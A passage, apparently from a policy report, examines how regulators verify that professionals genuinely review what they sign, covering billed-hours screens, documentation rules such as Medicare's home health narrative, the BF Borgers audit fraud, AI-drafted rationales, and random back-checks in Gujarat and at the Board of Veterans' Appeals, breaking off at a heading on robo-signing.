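Regulators can also use time to choose whom to investigate. They multiply the number of services someone reports by the normal time for each service, then check whether the total is believable. Suppose a doctor's bills for one week include 100 visits under a code that normally takes 40 minutes and 90 under a code that takes 25:

(100 × 40 + 90 × 25) ÷ 60 ≈ 104 hours

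If the doctor actually worked 52 hours, the visits took half as long on average as the codes imply.

Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, made this calculation for American doctors using Medicare data from 2012 and 2013. They found about 2,300 doctors whose bills implied more than 100 hours of work a week, about 3% of those with at least 20 hours of Medicare work. The threshold was generous because most doctors also treat patients outside Medicare. In a national survey they used as a benchmark, no doctor spent more than 50 hours a week on Medicare patients.

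The flagged doctors also chose codes for longer or more complex services more often than other doctors, especially where the extra payment was relatively high. This pattern fits exaggerated billing better than unusually long working hours. But this kind of screen can't distinguish a rushed visit from one the doctor billed under the wrong code, or from work an assistant did under the doctor's name.

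Matsumoto (2020), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked: Comment*, showed that Fang and Gong's estimates of doctors' hours could be too high. Fang and Gong had used data that combined each doctor's claims, and features of Medicare billing can make such data overstate the number of services. If the count is 10% too high, for example, a doctor who appears to work 105 hours a week billed for only about 95 and should not have been flagged. Matsumoto recommended that auditors use the individual claims instead. He also found errors in the original data and code.

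In their reply, Fang and Gong (2020) acknowledged the errors and the overcounting but disputed his estimate of the overcount. Correcting the errors led to a "modest decline" in the number of flagged doctors, according to the reply's appendix. The method is therefore still useful for deciding whom to investigate, but the figure of 2,300 is not the number of doctors who cheated.

The screen also misses most hurried work. A doctor who bills for 90 hours but works 45 would fall below the threshold. In professions without standard times, the screen can catch only extreme cases, such as Ralph Gulko's 673 debt-collection suits in a day or an insurer's doctor who denies claims in seconds.

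### Germany's routine checks

Germany's health insurance system uses this calculation. The fee schedule assigns a checking time to many services, and the regional associations that pay doctors add up those times. *Plausi-Zeiten sind manchmal alles andere als plausibel!*, a commentary in a German medical journal, explains that a further review begins if a doctor's total exceeds 12 hours on at least three days in a quarter, or 780 hours in the quarter (about 60 hours a week). The review can lead to a cut in fees.

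Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that a doctor billed wrongly. The rules of the doctors' association in Baden-Württemberg (KVBW, 2022) require it to conclude that the bills were wrong, from the time check alone or together with other findings, before it opens a separate procedure to correct them. This is a sensible safeguard because the standard times can be badly off. Rueprich, a doctor, told the German parliament that the average neurology and psychiatry practice in Saxony came to roughly 940 hours a quarter. It seems more likely that the standard times were too long for how these doctors worked than that the whole specialty overbilled or worked 72-hour weeks. A time check that flags the average doctor does little to help investigators choose whom to examine.

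The limits also rise when a practice employs more people. In an example from KVBW, a single-doctor practice with one full-time assistant of a certain kind may reach 24 hours a day and 1,170 hours a quarter before a check begins. The adjustment is fair if the assistant does a share of the work. But a busy doctor could hire an assistant who does very little and use the higher limit to avoid a check on his own rushed appointments.

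The journal commentary advises doctors to check their daily and quarterly totals before they submit their bills. This can help them catch mistakes, but because the limits are public, a dishonest doctor can also keep the quarterly total just below the limit, at 779 hours for example.

### Publishing auditors' hours

A regulator can make firms publish how much time senior people spend on the work they sign, instead of setting a minimum or looking for impossible totals. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), tried this in 2024. An audit partner typically signs off on work done largely by more junior staff, so investors could take a low share of partner hours as a sign that the partner had little time to review that work.

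The board approved the rule in November 2024. It would have required firms that audit larger listed companies to publish figures in eight areas, including partner and manager involvement and auditors' workloads, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics*. The rule still needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025) records that the board filed the rule on 22 November and had withdrawn it by 11 February 2025.

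The accounting industry had widely opposed the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that the board withdrew it after talks with an SEC that had changed sharply under the Trump administration, but kept the project on its agenda. The rule would have taken effect in October 2027 at the earliest, according to Pease Bell's *PCAOB vs AICPA Audit Standards*, so it provides no evidence about whether disclosure improves audits.

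The figures would have been easy to misread. If a partner spends 80 hours on an 8,000-hour audit, her 1% share might mean that she barely looked at it, or that she had an excellent team and spent her time on the riskiest accounts. Comparing similar audits would help, but the hours would come from the firms' own timesheets, and firms would have a reason to record partner hours more generously once investors chose auditors partly by them.

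### How to fake a time log

The simplest way to meet a logged minimum review time is to leave the file open until enough time has passed. Investigators can look for a cluster of approvals just after the minimum, because the time spent on genuine reviews should vary with the length and difficulty of the file. A reviewer who knows about this test can vary how long each file stays open.

Reviewers who enter their own times can record ten minutes for a two-minute review. An investigator can add up the entries and compare them with the working day. The total would look suspicious for someone who claimed ten minutes for each of 100 files in a day (16 hours 40 minutes), but not for someone who did the same with 40 files (6 hours 40 minutes). Padding is therefore easiest for reviewers with moderate workloads, and the log is most useful when an investigator also has a reliable count of files.

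Even a log kept by a computer can overstate review time when a reviewer opens many files at once. If a reviewer opens 20 files at 9:00 and approves them all at 9:10, the log records ten minutes for each file, or 200 minutes of review in a ten-minute period. A better system counts only the file in the active window, or counts overlapping time once and divides it between the open files. In this example, either method gives an average of 30 seconds per file.

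Software can also record which pages a reviewer opened, how far they scrolled, whether they looked at the supporting documents and what they changed. These records are more useful for detecting inadequate reviews than for confirming good ones. If a lawyer certifies that he checked a contract and the log shows that nobody opened it, his certificate is probably false, but a log showing that he opened it doesn't prove he read it. Edits are somewhat stronger evidence because they require the reviewer to do something to the draft, though a reviewer can make trivial changes just to have edits on record.

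Colonoscopy researchers have tried to measure useful time instead of total time. Lui, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted real-time monitoring of effective withdrawal time during colonoscopy*, used AI to assess 350 recordings and calculate an "effective" withdrawal time. When a randomly chosen patient with a detected adenoma was compared with a randomly chosen patient without one, the first had the longer effective time in about 80% of cases, compared with 70% for ordinary withdrawal time. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* describes a similar measure that counts only time when the camera has a clear, well-lit view of the bowel wall. A doctor could not increase this measure by leaving the camera still in a dark fold, but a clear view doesn't prove that the doctor was looking at the screen.

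Automatic measurements can also be wrong. *Inspection time during colonoscopy withdrawal* (Lahr, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI program that measures how long a doctor spends searching for polyps, excluding tasks such as washing the bowel and removing growths. In 100 procedures, the program's average was 9.6 minutes, while a researcher with a stopwatch measured 7.4. If an agency relied on the program to enforce an eight-minute minimum for searching, a doctor with those averages would wrongly pass. The program overstated the time for all 11 doctors, so the agency would be too lenient even if nobody tried to cheat.

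## Requirements to document the reviewer's reasoning

A time log can show that a reviewer had a file open for ten minutes, but not how she assessed it. Medicare, state licensing boards and the US audit regulator have therefore also required professionals to record what they examined and why they reached their decision.

A reviewer who has to give reasons must look for them, and may notice that the file doesn't support the conclusion. Written reasons also give a disciplinary board something to test, and they make faking a review less worthwhile. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes. If the rule requires only a signature, skipping the review saves all ten. If the reviewer must also write a paragraph of reasons, that might take two minutes after a real review, but six without one because the reasons have to be invented. An honest reviewer then spends twelve minutes and a dishonest one spends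 six, so faking saves six minutes instead of ten.

A record's usefulness depends on its form. In this table's examples, a doctor certifies that a patient is housebound and needs nursing at home.

| Record | Example | What an investigator can check | Cheapest way to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare signature | The doctor signs the certificate | Who signed, and when | Sign |
| Checklist | The doctor ticks "examined" and "housebound" | Whether a box is empty | Tick every box |
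| Free-text rationale | "Since her hip operation she cannot manage the steps outside her door" | Whether the details match the patient | Reuse old wording or invent details |
| Record of changes | The doctor deletes a treatment from the proposed care plan | What the doctor altered, and whether it mattered | Make trivial edits |

A checklist is good at exposing forgotten steps, but ticking a box takes the same effort whether or not the reviewer did the step. Free text is harder to fake only if it contains details of the case, because a phrase like "weak and housebound" would fit thousands of patients. A record of changes to the draft doesn't depend on the reviewer's own account of her work, but when the draft was right, the record is blank whether or not she checked it carefully.

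### Medicare's home health narrative

Medicare pays for nursing and therapy at home only if a doctor first certifies that the patient is homebound and needs skilled care. A home health agency provides the care and sends the bill. The agency often knows the patient better than the doctor does, and it earns nothing if the doctor refuses, so the obvious risk is that the doctor will sign whatever the agency sends.

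From January 2011, the Affordable Care Act addressed this risk by requiring the doctor to document that they, or another permitted clinician such as a nurse practitioner, had met the patient face to face. The meeting had to concern the main reason for the care and take place within the 90 days before care began or the 30 days after. One aim was to discourage doctors from relying solely on the agency's information, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *CY 2015 Home Health Prospective Payment System Rate Update* (2014).

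The law didn't define "document". The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, took the word to mean that the doctor had to give the date of the meeting and write a narrative explaining why the clinical findings showed that the patient was homebound and needed skilled care. Home health agencies objected that Congress had never asked for a narrative. CMS replied that it was reasonable to read "document" as requiring an explanation, because the law was meant to keep ineligible people off the benefit.

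Each year CMS has auditors check a sample of claims and estimates what share of payments broke its rules. The share for home health care changed dramatically:

| Annual report | Share of home health payments classed as improper |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2013 | 17.3% |
| Fiscal 2014 | 51.4% |
| Fiscal 2015 | 59.0% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 17.6% |

The 2014 and 2015 figures come from HHS, and the 2018 figure comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Could Use Comprehensive Error Rate*. At the 2014 rate, Medicare improperly paid about $9.4 billion for home health care in a year.

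The improper payment rate mostly reflected inadequate documentation, so it does not show that half the patients didn't need the care. A claim counted as improper if a required document was missing or did not adequately support the payment. CMS found that most documentation errors in the 2013 report occurred because the narrative did not adequately explain how the doctor's findings supported the claim. Home Health Line, a trade publication, reported that insufficient documentation caused more than 90% of errors in fiscal 2014 to 2017. If the same share applied to the dollar value of errors in 2014, all other errors accounted for about 5% of payments.

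The narrative requirement already applied to the claims behind the 2013 figure, so its introduction can't explain why the rate tripled a year later. Auditors probably began to enforce it more strictly, since the care and the doctors' writing are unlikely to have worsened that much in one year.

Strict enforcement of a paperwork rule also takes auditors little effort. In Report on Medicare Compliance's *Face-to-Face Encounter Rule Leads to FCA Settlement; All HHAs Will Be Audited* (2015), the lawyer Sanders called these claims "low-hanging fruit" because auditors could reject one for a missing element without considering whether the patient needed the care. The rule was supposed to make doctors think about eligibility, but it let auditors deny claims without assessing eligibility themselves. Agencies told CMS that auditors had denied whole claims because of a poor narrative even when the medical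 record clearly showed that the patient qualified.

Inadequate paperwork doesn't prove that the patient was eligible, either. When the HHS Office of Inspector General audited individual agencies, the improper payments it found were mainly for patients who weren't homebound or didn't need skilled care. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. An auditor who stops at an inadequate narrative doesn't find out whether there was also a more serious problem, and the inspector general may have chosen agencies that looked suspicious.

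The rule also penalised the wrong party, because the agency lost the payment if the doctor's narrative was inadequate. Agencies complained that they had no control over the doctors. CMS decided that from 2015 it would also refuse the doctor's separate fee for certifying a patient who turned out not to meet the criteria. That gave doctors a financial reason to certify patients carefully, although the fee is small compared with the cost of the care.

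### Whether the narrative changed anything

If the face-to-face rule had stopped many doctors from certifying ineligible patients, use of home health care should have fallen. Between 2010 and 2013, the number of 60-day episodes of care that Medicare paid for fell by only 1.8%, from 6.83 million to 6.71 million, while the number of patients rose by 1.5%.

The fall was concentrated in the five states with the most episodes per Medicare patient (Texas, Florida, Oklahoma, Mississippi and Louisiana), where overuse was most likely. Episodes fell by 8.0% in those states and rose by about 1.6% in the rest of the country. One would expect this pattern if the rule had deterred some unnecessary care, but CMS also cut payment rates and introduced new checks on therapy over the same period. CMS concluded only that the face-to-face rule might have contributed. Because the meeting and narrative requirements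 began together, their effects also can't be separated using these figures.

CMS dropped the narrative requirement for care starting on or after 1 January 2015. Doctors still had to meet the patient and certify the date of the meeting, but auditors would look for evidence of eligibility in the medical records of the doctor or the discharging hospital. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare payments, had asked CMS to keep the narrative for at least another year, warning that removing it would increase the risk of unnecessary care.

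MedPAC's concern was reasonable, but the medical record is probably better evidence than the narrative, which a doctor writes to get a claim paid. Notes from an ordinary appointment also have to be useful to whoever treats the patient next. But once payment depends on those notes, doctors have a reason to write them for the auditor as well.

CMS kept one narrative requirement, that doctors explain in writing why a patient needs a registered nurse to oversee otherwise unskilled care. Such visits made up only 1.5% of the total in 2012, and the need for them is less obvious than the need for a nurse to dress a wound. Asking for reasons only in rare cases that call for judgement seems sensible, because a doctor who writes a few explanations a year is less likely to develop a stock paragraph.

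Like the earlier rise, the later fall in the improper payment rate, to 17.6%, is poor evidence about care. CMS credited its own reviews of agencies' claims, some of which combined auditing with teaching. Dropping the narrative probably helped too, because it had been a very common reason for claims to fail. The remaining rules still led to errors. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2019) found that most home health errors in fiscal 2014 to 2017 concerned the face-to-face meeting or the doctor's certification. According to HomeCare's *OIG Report Addresses High-Risk Home Health Agencies*, the office used the auditors' existing data and did not review medical records itself.

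### Records of responsible control

Architects' licensing boards want evidence of what happened before the signature. A model rule from the National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), which Wyoming has copied, allows an architect to seal drawings only if she had "responsible control" over them. NCARB's *Rules of Conduct* defines this as the control and detailed knowledge that a competent architect would ordinarily have while the drawings are being prepared. Reviewing and correcting someone else's finished drawings doesn't qualify. This is stricter than the view Missouri's Supreme Court took of Bruce Bird, an engineer who reviewed and changed another professional's plans before sealing them.

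Several states require architects to keep records of how they controlled or reviewed other people's work. If an architect exercises control through a third party who isn't a registered architect, the New Mexico Administrative Code requires her to keep records for at least five years that show the extent of her control and her detailed knowledge of the work throughout its preparation. The Maine Department of Professional and Financial Regulation has a similar five-year rule for architects who integrate other people's work into their own. Their records must show how they reviewed and integrated it.

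Other rules put the burden of proof on the professional without listing particular records. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Professional responsibility*, which also covers engineers, requires professionals to be able to explain how they exercised control over the work they sealed. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects warned in *Aiding and Abetting Unlicensed Practice* (2025) that it had seen more licensees apparently helping unlicensed draftspeople to practise. Nebraska requires licensees to examine the work continuously as it develops and to be able to answer questions about the design decisions. A licensee who can't prove both to the board has broken the rule.

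The records these duties require are harder to fake than a paragraph written on the day of signing. A real project produces sketches, marked-up drawings, emails and minutes over several months, and other people hold copies of many of them. An architect who first saw the plans just before signing would have to forge months of these records. But a board normally asks for them only after it has reason to suspect someone, so a plan-stamper whose buildings cause no complaints may never have to produce them.

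NCARB's national models have also been inconsistent about record keeping. Its *Model Rules of Conduct* (2018) lets architects seal only work done under their responsible control, with a few exceptions, but has no record-keeping clause. A draft model law that NCARB (2020) circulated to state boards had a separate section on record keeping.

Nobody seems to publish a national count of architects disciplined for sealing work they didn't control. In a course description, NCARB lists misuse of the seal among the most common reasons for disciplinary action, but gives no figures. The Nebraska board's July 2025 newsletter, which carried its warning about draftspeople, reported two recently resolved cases, one concerning unsealed plans and the other an engineer who had not shown that he had completed his continuing education. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since a high number could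 mean that plan-stamping was common or that a board was good at catching it.

### Audit workpapers and BF Borgers

Auditors of listed American companies have some of the most detailed documentation rules of any profession. Their files, called workpapers, must show what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. *AS 1215*, a standard set by the audit regulator, the PCAOB, also requires the file to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and on what date. The file should allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand all this.

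Some requirements make a false file riskier to produce. Auditors must identify the items they inspected, for example by recording that they took every 40th invoice starting with number 452. Someone checking the file can then pull invoices 452, 492 and 532 and see whether the auditor missed something. The file must also include significant information that contradicts the auditor's conclusion and a record of disagreements within the team, so a file from a difficult audit that shows no doubts or disputes would look suspicious.

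The standard also limits later tampering. Auditors must finish their reviews before they release the report, and they must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing it. The PCAOB recently shortened this deadline from 45 days. After the deadline, auditors can't delete anything, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. If the file doesn't show that a step took place, an auditor's spoken assurance isn't enough to prove that it did.

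BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm with hundreds of clients, produced files that looked compliant without doing much of the work. The SEC (2024) found that the owner, Benjamin Borgers, had staff copy workpapers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and pass them off as new. The workpapers described planning meetings that never took place and recorded approvals that Borgers and a second reviewer had not given.

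BF Borgers's audit software let each person sign off electronically. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, Borgers gave one employee several usernames, and that employee signed as the junior auditor, the partner and the second reviewer within seconds.

The failures affected more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from auditing for SEC purposes, without admitting or denying the findings.

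Detailed rules therefore didn't prevent at least two and a half years of fake reviews. They did make the fraud easier to prove, because investigators could compare papers from year to year and see how quickly the sign-offs followed one another. Other warnings didn't depend on the wording of the files. PCAOB inspectors had found problems in every audit they checked in 2022, and they had earlier reported that a single partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which leaves about 14 hours for each in a 2,080-hour year.

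Electronic sign-offs are only as reliable as the controls on the software. Thomson Reuters' *Workpaper sign offs*, a manual for one audit program, explains that the program records the name on the user's account and warns of edits made after a sign-off. But users with the right permissions can remove the warnings, delete a sign-off or change its date and time. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sign off workpapers*, users of the same program can also sign off many workpapers at once, with a date of their choice. These features have innocent uses, such as correcting a mistake, but an investigator would still want a separate history of every change, which nobody at the firm could edit.

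### Rationales written by software

Templates and copying weakened written reasons long before generative AI. Electronic medical records let a doctor copy yesterday's note or insert a standard paragraph with a few keystrokes. This saves time when little has changed, but the note may describe an examination that took place last week or not at all. Copying leaves traces, however, because repeated wording is easy to search for and copied notes often contain errors such as the wrong date or a symptom the patient has recovered from.

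A language model removes many of those traces because it can write a new explanation for every file, using details from that file. If BF Borgers had used one to rewrite the old workpapers and insert the new year's figures, the papers would not have matched so obviously. But the sign-offs would still have come seconds apart, and the planning meetings would still not have happened.

AI also increases the incentive to fake a review. In the earlier example, a reviewer who hadn't read the file had to spend six minutes inventing reasons. If software writes them in a few seconds, she spends almost no time, compared with about ten minutes for an honest review. Faking a review then saves as much time as it did when the rule required only a signature.

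If writing reasons helps people notice gaps in their own thinking, even an honest reviewer who only reads a finished explanation may notice fewer of them. The explanation may also repeat the draft's mistakes. Suppose an AI system drafts a treatment plan and overlooks a drug allergy on page 30 of the record. If the same system then writes the doctor's reasons for approving the plan, it will probably overlook the allergy again, and the reasons will make the plan look more thoroughly checked than it was. The nurses' double-checks had a similar weakness, because the first nurse usually gave the second nurse information that could sway her.

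Medicine already faces this problem, because many doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to sign. A scribe can improve the record if the doctor would otherwise have written it from memory that evening. But the doctor's own note was some evidence of what the doctor had noticed and thought important, whereas a drafted note mainly shows what people said in the room, along with any errors the software made. Regulators can't tell from the time saved on writing, a main selling point of these tools, whether doctors correct those errors before they sign.

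CMS's decision to rely on the medical record instead of a narrative looks less secure as a result. An AI tool given Medicare's criteria could draft every note to include a reason the patient is homebound. This would prevent pointless denials for patients who are homebound, but for those who aren't, it would leave the auditor with a persuasive record and little reason to look further.

Architects face a different difficulty because their rules require control during preparation, but software can produce a set of drawings before anyone can supervise. According to Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*, NCARB's board acknowledged that AI raises legitimate questions about how the architect's responsibility might change. An architect could perhaps show control by keeping her instructions to the software, the versions she rejected and her reasons for changing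 the rest. A board that accepted only records of this kind would still have to decide how much direction is enough to count as control.

### Records that are still costly to fake

The most reliable records come from someone other than the reviewer. If a doctor claims to have met a patient, an auditor can check the clinic's appointment records or ask the patient or the receptionist. The CFPB required outside records in its orders against two debt-collection law firms, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates in 2015 and Pressler in 2016. The orders barred the firms from suing unless they held specified documents supporting the individual debt. A lawyer with an AI tool can produce a convincing explanation of why a debt is valid, but he can't produce the original creditor's records without forging them. This requirement makes a review possible but doesn't ensure that it takes place, because the lawyer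 may not read the documents.

Records that build up during the work are also hard to forge, as long as the reviewer can't alter them later. A dated question to the person who prepared the draft, with the answer, is better evidence than a paragraph saying the reviewer "considered all relevant issues". Someone could automate these exchanges too, but a second person would have to take part in the deception or fail to notice it.

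Records of a reviewer's changes to AI drafts are more useful when a regulator looks at many files together. Suppose audits show that 5% of drafts contain an error that a competent reviewer would correct. The chance that 100 randomly chosen drafts contain no such error is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. A reviewer who approves 100 drafts without changing any has therefore almost certainly missed something. This calculation requires a reliable estimate of the error rate, which can't come from the reviewer's own records.

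Finally, a regulator can ask the signer to explain a file in person, soon after the sign-off and without notes. Nebraska's requirement that professionals be able to answer questions about their decisions would support this. The PCAOB is right that a spoken explanation doesn't prove that someone did the work, because an auditor could study the file the night before. A surprise interview would prevent such preparation. A reviewer who approved a file yesterday and can't say what was difficult about it probably didn't examine it closely, however good the written rationale is. People forget routine cases, especially after reviewing dozens in a day, so the questions should concern files that raised a real problem.

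## Random audits, back-checks and planted test cases

Time logs and written reasons usually come from the reviewer or her employer. An auditor can instead re-examine a sample of finished files to see whether the reviewer was right to sign them. How much this reveals depends on the sample size, the error rate and the auditor's skill.

### What a sample can show

Suppose a share *e* of a reviewer's approved files contain an error, and an auditor picks *n* of them at random. If the auditor recognises every error, then

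chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

because (1 − e)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* files are sound. For an auditor who recognises only half the errors, replace *e* with *e*/2. With an error rate of 1%, the chances are:

| Files sampled | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

The total number of files hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so auditors learn about as much from checking 300 files when the total is 300,000 as when it is 10,000. But an auditor who misses half the errors has to check twice as many files to have the same chance of finding one as an auditor who misses none.

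Finding a single error doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer who reads nothing approves all the flawed drafts, while a careful one who catches three-quarters of them leaves errors in about 0.5% of files. In a sample of 100 files, the careless reviewer has a 13% chance of showing no errors, and the careful one has a 39% chance of showing at least one. With a sample of 300, an auditor could flag anyone with four or more errors. This would catch the careless reviewer about 85% of the time and wrongly flag the careful one about 7% of the time.

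Auditors can also choose files by warning signs, as the Social Security Administration does when it picks judges for focused reviews. This usually finds more errors per file, but it can't show how common errors are in the other files, and a reviewer who knows the signs can avoid triggering them. A random sample, like the recheck of 10% of negative Pap slides, has neither problem.

### When an audit deters

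Audits can also prevent careless review if reviewers expect to pay for it. For a reviewer who cares only about money, the condition is

audit probability × penalty > gain from skipping the review

Suppose skipping a review saves a lawyer ten minutes, worth $30, and an auditor checks 5% of files. If the auditor can always tell that nobody reviewed a file, any penalty above $600 makes skipping unprofitable. But an auditor who re-examines finished work can usually see only whether it contains errors, not whether anyone reviewed it. If only 2% of files contain an error, the chance that a skipped review leads to a penalty is 5% × 2%, or one in 1,000, and the penalty has to exceed $30,000. If the auditor recognises only half the errors, it has to exceed $60,000. Daniel Bock won $1,000, far less than either amount, from the firm whose lawyer spent four seconds on his file.

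Many professionals would do the work without any threat, and losing a licence is a far heavier penalty than a fine. Still, the example shows why audits deter weakly when errors are rare, unless the penalties are large or the auditor can detect the skipped review itself.

### Back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of checking auditors' work. Factories there with high pollution potential must file a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor certified by the state visits the plant, measures its pollution and reports to the regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose a client.

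*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the price of an audit was often too low to pay for the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors presumably made up readings without taking samples.

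Gujarat's High Court, which created the scheme in 1996, had included safeguards. An audit team could handle at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. The volume cap failed because auditors already had enough time but lacked a reason to report high readings. Each plant needed three visits of about a day, so 15 plants took only about 45 days of visits a year.

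The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
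- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in the old system and found that 29% of auditors' readings there falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%.

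The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often under the new one, so the improvement can't be only the result of more honest firms joining.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. One standard deviation of a common measure of organic waste in water was 203 milligrams per litre, nearly seven times the legal limit of 30. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern probably arose because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities,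 in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The average fall depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations.

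### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Higher pay without back-checks would let an auditor keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get more business, even with occasional back-checks. They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher pay reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

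The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. Readings in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, while readings in the old system stayed roughly flat. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the bonus is the obvious explanation.

More frequent inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results from a parallel trial that doubled government inspections from about two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

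The new system may also weaken over time. Plants and back-checkers had only two years to build the kind of relationship that had corrupted the original audits. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and leave out part of the cost of reducing it.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

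A random audit in the United States had much less effect. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals of Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decisions on disability pay and other benefits. Staff attorneys help write the Board's decisions and a judge signs them. For nearly 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for a second reading by a separate team of attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

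Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, treated this random selection as an experiment, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed to the court above the Board, or how often that court overturned or sent back a decision. The estimates were precise enough to detect a useful effect.

*New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that the Board of Veterans' Appeals told Congress and the public for over a decade that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when reviewers found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. The Board also reported 94% accuracy for 2018, after its output had risen in one year from 52,661 decisions to 85,288 (SIEPR's *When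 the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*).

The two sets of figures measure different things. Veterans and their lawyers presumably appeal the decisions that look weakest, so a high return rate among appealed cases doesn't mean that most decisions are wrong. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from GAO, reports further objections from the Board's officials. They said that the court rarely reverses a decision outright and that most returned cases concern inadequate explanations, which they consider a subjective standard. They added that the VA and the veteran's lawyer often agree to send a case back before any judge has examined it. These are fair objections to using the court's figures as an error rate, but court officials told GAO that such agreements generally involve either an admission of error by the VA or a need for more information. None of this affects the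 comparison by Ho and colleagues, because the drafts that got the extra review were chosen at random.

### Why the results differed

The Board's reviewers could flag only "undebatable" errors, and most of the team and its chief had to agree. In fiscal 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts (8%) under the newer appeals process. Correcting those errors could therefore have prevented appeals in at most 8% of the reviewed cases. In Gujarat, back-checkers took a new measurement and compared the numbers, so they could identify a false reading even if it looked plausible on paper.

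The consequences also differed. In the second year in Gujarat, an inaccurate auditor earned a third less per audit than an accurate one. A veterans' judge received only a memo, which the judge could ignore, and Curda found that the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors. Cutting judges' pay over disputed rulings is risky because it could let an agency control how they decide cases. The Board could still have recorded whether its advice had any effect, without punishing anyone.

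The Gujarat back-checkers worked for outside colleges and reported to the researchers, who wanted to know how often auditors lied. The Board's reviewers worked for the agency whose accuracy they were measuring, and finding more errors would have lowered the published accuracy rate that affected its reputation and funding. Ho and colleagues, including David Ames, who had run the review office, concluded from internal records that the programme probably failed because of its design.

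The two experiments also tested different things. In Gujarat, the whole system of rewards changed for some plants and not for others, so the results include any deterrent effect. At the Board, every judge faced the same chance of review. If that chance made judges more careful, it would have improved both reviewed and unreviewed cases, so comparing them would not have shown the effect. The study therefore shows that second readings did little for the decisions the team read. A deterrent effect on the rest is possible but unlikely, because judges had little to lose.

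Since December 2024, the Board has required judges to state whether they will correct each flagged error, and officials said that most agree to, according to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). As of March 2025, the Board had not finished a plan to study why errors occur and why the court returns cases. It also rejected GAO's recommendation to study whether judges decide similar cases consistently, citing judges' independence.

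### The mortgage settlement after robo-signing

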